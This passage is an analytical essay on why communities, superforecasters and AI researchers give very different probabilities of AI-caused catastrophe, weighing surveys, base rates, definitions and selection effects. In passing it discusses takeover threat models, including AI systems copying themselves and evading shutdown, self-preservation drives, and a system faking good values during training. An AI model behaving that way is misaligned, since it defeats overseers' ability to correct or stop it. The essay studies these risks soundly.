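If the critic is right, part of the gap arises because some people already had a probability in mind and others made one up when asked, and an outsider's 5% may reflect anything from real worry to politeness. The inconsistent answers in the ESPAI surveys support this reading. AI Impacts could test it by asking the same researchers the same question again a month later. Those who made up a number should change their answers more than those with a settled belief, who should mostly repeat theirs.

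Practice doesn't make the estimates stable, however. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the concerned group twice how likely existential catastrophe would be if a pair of AI disasters with a rising death toll occurred before 2030. The median was 37% when participants spent about ten minutes answering and 17% when they spent about an hour, so the same event made them more worried in the first set of answers and less worried in the second. Willingness to give numbers also can't explain the gap between community members and superforecasters, since both groups habitually give them.

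### Long arguments and base rates

Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration cited technologies that people had feared too much, such as computers at the turn of the millennium, and noted how slowly new inventions spread. The concerned group pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out humanity or that humanity would keep living safely beside something smarter.

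The choice of comparison can determine almost the whole estimate. Humans have existed for roughly 3,000 centuries without dying out. Under a standard rule for events that have never happened, this gives an extinction chance of about 1 in 3,000 per century, or 0.033%. Someone who instead compares people facing AI with large mammals facing people would start from 30% if 30% of those species died out.

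Most people should be unsure which comparison is better. Giving the mammals a weight of 10% produces an estimate of 3%, the same as the median of the AI experts in the XPT. Staying at the sceptics' 0.12% requires a weight below 0.3%, and reaching the concerned group's 20% requires about two-thirds. On these invented figures, a person needs more confidence in one comparison to hold the low estimate than to hold the high one. A sceptic could fairly object that the mammals took thousands of years to disappear, so their fate supports a much lower figure for the next 75 years.

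The groups also structured their arguments differently. A concerned participant noticed that sceptics listed what must go wrong for humanity to die out, while his own side listed what must go right for it to survive. If each list has three steps and each step has a 60% chance, the first gives a 22% chance of doom and the second gives 78%, because survival then requires all three steps. Neither list is wrong in itself, but someone who has written only one has probably assumed the answer. Writing both and finding out why they disagree is a better check than arguing about any single step.

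### What counts as a catastrophe

Carlsmith's sixth premise, that a permanent AI takeover would be a catastrophe, is partly a judgement about value, unlike the others. Tom gives it 70% because he can imagine AI systems running the world kindly. Using Lena's 95% would raise his total only from 1.6% to 2.2%, so how he defines catastrophe has little effect on his estimate.

Estimates of doom depend partly on whether lost potential counts. One EA Forum user regarded even a gentle AI takeover as doom if it kept humans from settling space. His P(doom) was about 75% by that definition and 15% by the one most respondents chose. No evidence about AI could close such a gap, because the difference comes from the definitions.

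This can't fully explain the survey gap, since ESPAI and the Summit poll both asked about extinction or disempowerment. Members may still read "disempowerment" more broadly, because they are far more familiar with the idea of humanity's lost potential. Asking separately about extinction, loss of control and a disappointing future would remove most of the ambiguity.

The definition in the adversarial collaboration had the opposite problem, because it left out any takeover that people survive in reasonable numbers. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly because they had come to think takeover was more likely than extinction. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, a reader called the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading. He largely agreed with the concerned group, but thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as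 extremely bad outcomes in general. He also wondered how to classify a future in which people hand decisions to AI advisers that really represent their interests. Some participants in the study didn't regard the displacement of humans as necessarily bad.

### When a shared assumption is a bias

An assumption can be widely shared without being a bias, as physicists' belief in electrons is. It becomes a bias if people would keep it whatever the evidence, so showing that most members believe in instrumental convergence and most outsiders don't is only a first step toward showing bias.

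One sign that members hold their view without support would be that they refuse to lower their estimates when their predictions fail. Critics can check for this because the concerned group has said how its estimates would change. Its median would fall from 25% to about 23% if no evaluator finds by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves and evade shutdown. That small drop is reasonable because the group already thought such a finding unlikely. The median would fall to 2% if most specialists came to agree that someone had solved the alignment problem in principle. Members who still answered 25% after that would have no support for their view.

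Another sign would be a double standard, where members accept long chains of reasoning about AI but reject equally long ones that lead to conclusions they dislike. Their trust in such arguments would then not be based on method. The Forecasting Research Institute has proposed studying whether the difference between the groups persists in other debates, and whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately. Researchers could show both groups old arguments about forgotten technologies, without revealing the outcomes, and compare their judgements with what happened.

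Both groups also tended to trust only their own side, which is suspicious. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, but the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. If superforecasters became more worried, the median sceptic would go up to 1%, while the concerned group would barely react. A community that updates only on its own experts can share an error for a long time, though people may have good reasons to trust those who think as they do.

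Some AI results have already tested the sceptics' main assumption, that the world changes slowly. In the XPT, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that then occurred. It is a weak source, but its account agrees with the institute's own finding that superforecasters underestimated progress.

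The sceptics can reply that their case never depended on AI's test results. In 2023 they gave AI a slightly higher chance than the concerned group did of passing the study's coding milestone by 2030, and twice the chance of solving novel mathematical problems. They argue that society takes a long time to absorb new abilities and usually reacts to danger before it gets out of hand. That distinction is fair, and part of their argument can be checked in 2030. The concerned group put the chance that governments would require testing of AI models before release at 80%, while the sceptics put it at 10%, even though their argument relies on society to respond.

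The sceptics face a harder question about what evidence would count against their view. Their median estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if an evaluator found the self-copying abilities, so most of them can't be accused of ignoring evidence. Blake's would rise only from 0.20% to 0.22%. Another sceptic, James, explained that the abilities might be weak, that a system might have them without harming anyone, and that people would respond by strengthening their safeguards. Each of these points is sensible, but a person could make them about every new demonstration until it was too late to act.

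A few concerned participants said they would be reassured if tests found dangerous abilities, because it would show that evaluators were catching them in time. Others said they would be alarmed. Either reaction can be consistent, as long as the opposite result would move the same person the other way. Someone who would be more worried by either result should already have raised their estimate before anyone ran the tests.

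## Whether members have better arguments

Members' estimates may be higher because they know good arguments that most outsiders haven't heard. If so, outsiders who learn the arguments should become more worried, and few people who know them well should remain unconvinced. Members should also be better than outsiders at forecasting events related to the arguments, such as progress in AI. None of these results would prove the explanation, since bad arguments persuade people too, but the explanation would be doubtful if all three predictions failed.

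### What AI researchers know about the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI researchers to find out how well they know the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

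At least 37% of those surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. According to the paper's results section, 21% knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it, and another 16% knew a little. The remaining 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard the name, so the share who had heard of it is probably higher than 37%. The paper's abstract wrongly gives that share as only 21%.

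People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Among the same experts, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", the textbook term for choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data, though many of them probably do this in their work. Similarly, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. At least 14% must therefore have accepted something close to its conclusion without knowing the term.

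Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. This is a weak link by most standards, though Field calls it strong in the conclusion. Some other comparisons look stronger. Of the people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of everyone else.

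The safety researchers probably account for part of that difference. Their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, so apparently only seven of them rated the statements, and their average on this one was too low for any of the seven to have agreed with it. If all seven knew the term, excluding them would raise the 15% to a little over 20%. That is still well below 41%, but it is only about four people out of nineteen.

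Even a strong correlation could not show that the arguments persuade people. Imagine 100 researchers, 30 of whom have read about AI risk. Of those 30 readers, 21 are worried (70%), compared with 28 of the other 70 (40%). There are at least two ways this could have happened:

- **Persuasion.** At first 40 of the 100 were worried. The 30 readers were a random group, and reading changed the minds of half the unworried ones.
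- **Selection.** At first 49 were worried. Worried people were more likely to read about AI risk, and reading changed nobody's mind.

The persuasion case and the selection case produce the same survey results. But if the remaining 70 researchers now read the same material, 21 more would become worried in the persuasion case and none in the selection case.

Field leans towards persuasion, and suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. He sorted the nine statements using a classification from *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), which compares scepticism about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism and recommends ways to reduce it among AI researchers. Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%. Starting from a paper that treats doubt as a problem to correct may have encouraged Field to attribute it to ignorance.

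One part of the survey could separate persuasion from selection, because Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about AI or other new technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents became slightly more worried, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and readers of the magazine article responded much like the others. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only five minutes of reading, which is a poor substitute for learning an argument properly.

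Some respondents explained why the texts didn't convince them. One complained of a lack of evidence, and another said that nobody with a "scientific brain" would predict the future by extending a line on a graph. These readers had understood the argument and rejected its method. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* traced the dispute to how much weight people give abstract arguments. The commenter recommended making the case from evidence about existing systems, or debating openly how cautious standards of evidence should be. If the commenter is right about the source of the dispute, more exposure to the same abstract arguments would not help much.

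Of all Field's respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone who puts the risk at 3% could find that alarming and still think that members who say 30% are exaggerating.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

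The audience at the March 2026 Harvard event became more worried. Soares presented his case for about 13 minutes, discussed it with Kestin for 35, and then took questions. Kestin raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Kestin and Soares found that the mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% and that the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

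The changes depended on how much people had already heard or read about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

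Newcomers changed most, which is roughly what one would expect if they were hearing good arguments for the first time and people who already knew the case had little left to learn. The experts' fall comes from two people.

But before the talk, attendees' familiarity with the arguments had no significant relationship with their estimates. If learning the arguments raised estimates permanently, the well-read attendees should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. The effect may fade, or differences in who chose to attend may have hidden it. A newcomer who goes to a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is probably unusually worried, while an expert may go out of professional interest.

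This is a weak test in any case, because the audience was not typical. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey that used the same wording. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 129 answered the first poll and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match the two sets of answers for 89 people, about half the audience. If nobody else changed their mind, the average rise across the whole audience was about 3 points.

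The speaker also co-wrote the study, there was no comparison audience, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted. The polls were anonymous, but people who have just listened to someone argue that AI will kill everyone may still feel expected to give a higher number.

Attendees also became more confident in their estimates, and newcomers' confidence rose most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Because confidence and estimates tended to rise together, Kestin and Soares think people really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but an hour with a persuasive speaker could also make people more confident of something false. A stronger test would randomly assign people to hear either Soares or an equally able sceptic, and poll both groups again six months later. If the case for worry is better, it should change people's estimates more, and more of that change should last.

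The Harvard audience was extremely receptive. At the other extreme, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, whom the organisers chose for their low estimates, barely moved in eight weeks. The machine-learning researchers in Field's study are closer to typical outsiders than either group, but they read for only five minutes. Nobody has yet taught the arguments thoroughly to a random sample of outsiders and measured the effect.

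### Who forecast AI progress better

Nobody can score an estimate of extinction by 2100 yet, but some of the XPT's short-term questions about AI have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute published the average probability that each group gave to each of four results that later occurred. Three are scores on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

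| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so. The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so a group that was right about that one trend would do better on every question. The four results are therefore only somewhat stronger evidence than a single result, which would favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

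It isn't clear whether the experts who forecast the test scores well were mostly community members or machine-learning researchers with no ties to either community. More than half of the XPT's experts had never been to an effective altruism meetup, and the institute's summary doesn't separate their results from those of the experts who had.

The experts may also just expect technology in their own field to advance quickly. Climate experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The AI experts are a different group, but if both groups tend to expect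 rapid progress, the AI experts were partly lucky to work in the field where it happened.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat two very simple methods, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The success of the second method counts somewhat against Field's respondent who thought no scientist would extend a line on a graph. But the simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, and a trend that holds for two years can still break before 2100.

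The institute found no correlation between participants' forecasting accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. If better arguments led to both higher risk estimates and more accurate forecasts, the most accurate participants should have been the most worried. The lack of correlation doesn't favour low estimates either. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, so the accuracy scores mostly measure skill at other subjects.

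The main disagreement in the adversarial collaboration was about whether powerful AI would turn against people, and even perfect forecasts of test scores would not settle that. The superforecasters' errors should make them doubt their other assumptions about slow change, such as how long businesses will take to adopt AI. Those errors are much weaker evidence about what goals an AI system would have.

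People who expect fast progress can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI systems can fix real software problems. The best score rose from 72% to nearly 80% by the end of 2025, but some forecasters had expected about 90% because scores on such tests often rise quickly once they begin to climb.

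The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Bostrom is one of the people who started the worry about AI, so his opinion is an odd way to settle a dispute about the communities' judgement.

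### Whether members hear only one side

Someone can evaluate every argument she hears correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion if her friends pass on only some of them. Suppose there are ten good arguments that AI is dangerous and ten equally good arguments that it isn't. Each alarming argument doubles the odds she gives to catastrophe, and each reassuring one halves them. If she starts at 5% and hears all twenty, she will finish at 5%. If she hears nine of the alarming arguments and three of the reassuring ones, her odds double a net six times, from 1:19 to 64:19, and she finishes at 77%.

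The comment *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects* describes one way selection might produce agreement among effective altruists. They may choose who should do research partly by who has already published arguments they agree with. The chosen researchers' agreement then looks like evidence, although it partly reflects how the community chose them. The comment adds that members don't seem to realise how qualitative the arguments are, which makes the filtering harder to notice than it would be if the arguments produced checkable numbers.

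Outsiders also hear a filtered set of arguments. In the same example, an outsider who starts at 5% but hears three alarming arguments and nine reassuring ones will finish at 0.08%, close to the sceptics' median in the adversarial collaboration. Members may also hold back some of their most alarming arguments if spelling them out would help people build dangerous systems. A critic who shows that a community filters arguments therefore still has to produce the missing arguments and show that they are good.

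David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, spent three years at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which has close ties to effective altruism, under a contract that reserved half his time for longtermism. In February 2025 he told Pierson and Gibert, in the podcast episode *David Thorstad*, that he doesn't think existential risk is very high. He thinks the argument from the vast size of humanity's future is decent, but that the movement also turned to the far future for a social reason, which is that transhumanists joined it with a long-standing interest in futuristic technology.

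Thorstad's career is some evidence against the strongest version of the filtering objection. An institute close to effective altruism employed him while he wrote against longtermism. Pierson and Gibert, who started their podcast with a grant from the movement, told him that many effective altruists regard him as one of their best critics. Members evidently can hear the other side if they want to. But praising a critic is easy, and a funder moving money away from AI because of what he wrote would be a better sign of openness.

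He has also criticised how effective altruists use examples. According to *Epistemics Part 2 Examples*, an EA Forum post that shares his essay, the examples often undermine the case they are meant to support when examined closely. Those he discusses include the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the treaty banning biological weapons. Both concern man-made pandemics, so they are evidence about how the movement argues, not about AI. The poster shared the essay because they thought effective altruists needed stronger arguments about existential risk.

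Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI will improve itself until it rapidly becomes far more intelligent than people. He repeated the argument in November 2025 on Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, where he said he wants people to put more time and money into the world's most pressing present problems. If correct, his argument could rule out the fastest routes to disaster, but AI systems could still gain control gradually as people hand over more decisions to them. Thorstad also has a preferred conclusion, so his arguments warrant the same scrutiny for omissions as those of members.

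*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), by Katja Grace, who runs the ESPAI surveys, is one of the most detailed lists of arguments missing from the case for AI catastrophe. It summarises the usual case in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be terrible for people, and the systems will therefore probably make the future terrible. Grace then looks for gaps in each step.

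She objects to the first step because "pursuing goals" covers very different things. A system can reliably tidy a house by following thousands of simple rules, without looking for new ways to achieve tidiness or wanting to control anything. Customers may prefer such systems if ones that pursue goals more single-mindedly cause trouble. Defenders of the usual argument reply that such rules are enough only for easy tasks. They argue that if people want AI to do something nobody can do now, such as ending all disease, the system has to find methods nobody has thought of, and acquiring resources or deceiving people will help with many of them.

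Grace's objection to the second step concerns how close an AI system's values must be to ours. Yudkowsky argued that leaving out a single human value, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace points out that a drawing of a face without a nose also looks terribly wrong, yet AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A system that learned human values as well as current systems learn faces might be close enough. A commenter on her list replied that values are much harder to test than faces, which anyone can check. Grace acknowledges that a system might pretend to have the right values during training, in which case its real ones could be almost anything.

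She doubts the last step, that taking over the world would help with most goals. Her example is wanting romance in her life. Controlling the universe would probably help, but it is so difficult that the plan is absurd. A takeover might be easier for an AI system, but perhaps not easy enough to be its best plan. A defender can answer that AI systems will keep getting more capable, so a takeover that is absurd for one system may be sensible for its successor. But people will also get better at controlling AI, and can use some systems to watch others, so the ability needed for a takeover will keep rising too.

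Finally, Grace replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" throughout the argument. Corporations also pursue goals that differ from ours, accumulate power and can do things no individual can, but they have not destroyed humanity. The obvious reply is that corporations consist of people, who restrain them and would die with everyone else. She answers that the original argument must then include these differences, because otherwise it would apply equally to corporations.

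Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely. Her list therefore counts more against the 90% estimates in the communities than against the Summit's median of 25%. She has since worked on the opposite case too. In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, Grace and Young (2024) collect reasons for worry and ask readers what they think of them. A member who reads both lists sees a less one-sided set of arguments than the filtering objection assumes, though members choose whether to read both.

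### Worried outsiders and unworried insiders

An opinion is better evidence when it goes against what a person's colleagues, friends and employers believe. Someone who joins a rationalist group house and comes to fear AI might just be fitting in. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, however, had spent decades in academic machine learning, where most people ignored AI risk until recently. Both signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2025) lists Hinton first among the advocates of strong safeguards against catastrophe.

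Hinton and Bengio's worry shows that people can take the danger seriously without having come from the communities. It is weaker evidence that the arguments convince everyone who understands AI. The two shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who in 2023 put the chance of catastrophe below 1%. All three had similar training, achievements and access to evidence. And since about a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 ESPAI gave estimates of 25% or more, some famous researchers were bound to be worried.

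Hinton's estimate of 10–20% already takes other people's opinions into account. His own impression, which is above 50%, is a better guide to how the evidence looks to an independent expert. Averaging the lower figure with LeCun's estimate could count the sceptics twice, because LeCun may be one of the people whose opinions lowered it.

The worried outsiders are also less separate from the communities than they once were. In 2024 Hinton and Bengio, with more than twenty co-authors, published an article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. One co-author, Jan Brauner, had also worked with Grace on the 2023 ESPAI. Such collaborations are normal among people who agree about a problem, but they make it harder to treat Hinton's and Bengio's current views as an independent check on the communities' views.

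Other people know the arguments well and still give low estimates. William MacAskill helped found effective altruism and gives 1–10%, a range that includes the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI medians. His estimate is hard to explain by ignorance or by a wish to fit in with the most worried members. Thorstad was never a member but worked among members for years. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have debated prominent insiders such as Daniel Kokotajlo at length. They expect advanced AI to spread slowly through the economy, and think people can limit the danger by controlling AI systems even without aligning them.

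So informed critics exist, although it is hard to say whether they are few. Swoboda and colleagues observed that scepticism about existential risk from AI had received plenty of media coverage but little rigorous examination. Sceptics could have a rigorous case and still publish little, because people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to spend a year refuting it. Suppose 1,000 scholars know the arguments and 800 are unconvinced. If one in 50 of the unconvinced writes about the subject and one in five of the convinced does, there will be 16 sceptical authors and 40 worried ones. A reader who counted authors would wrongly conclude that most informed scholars were worried.

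Paying people to study the arguments, whatever they conclude, would avoid this problem. Open Philanthropy came close to doing so with the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report. They apparently ended up less worried than he was, but we have no record of their estimates from before they read his case, so we can't tell whether the arguments moved them.
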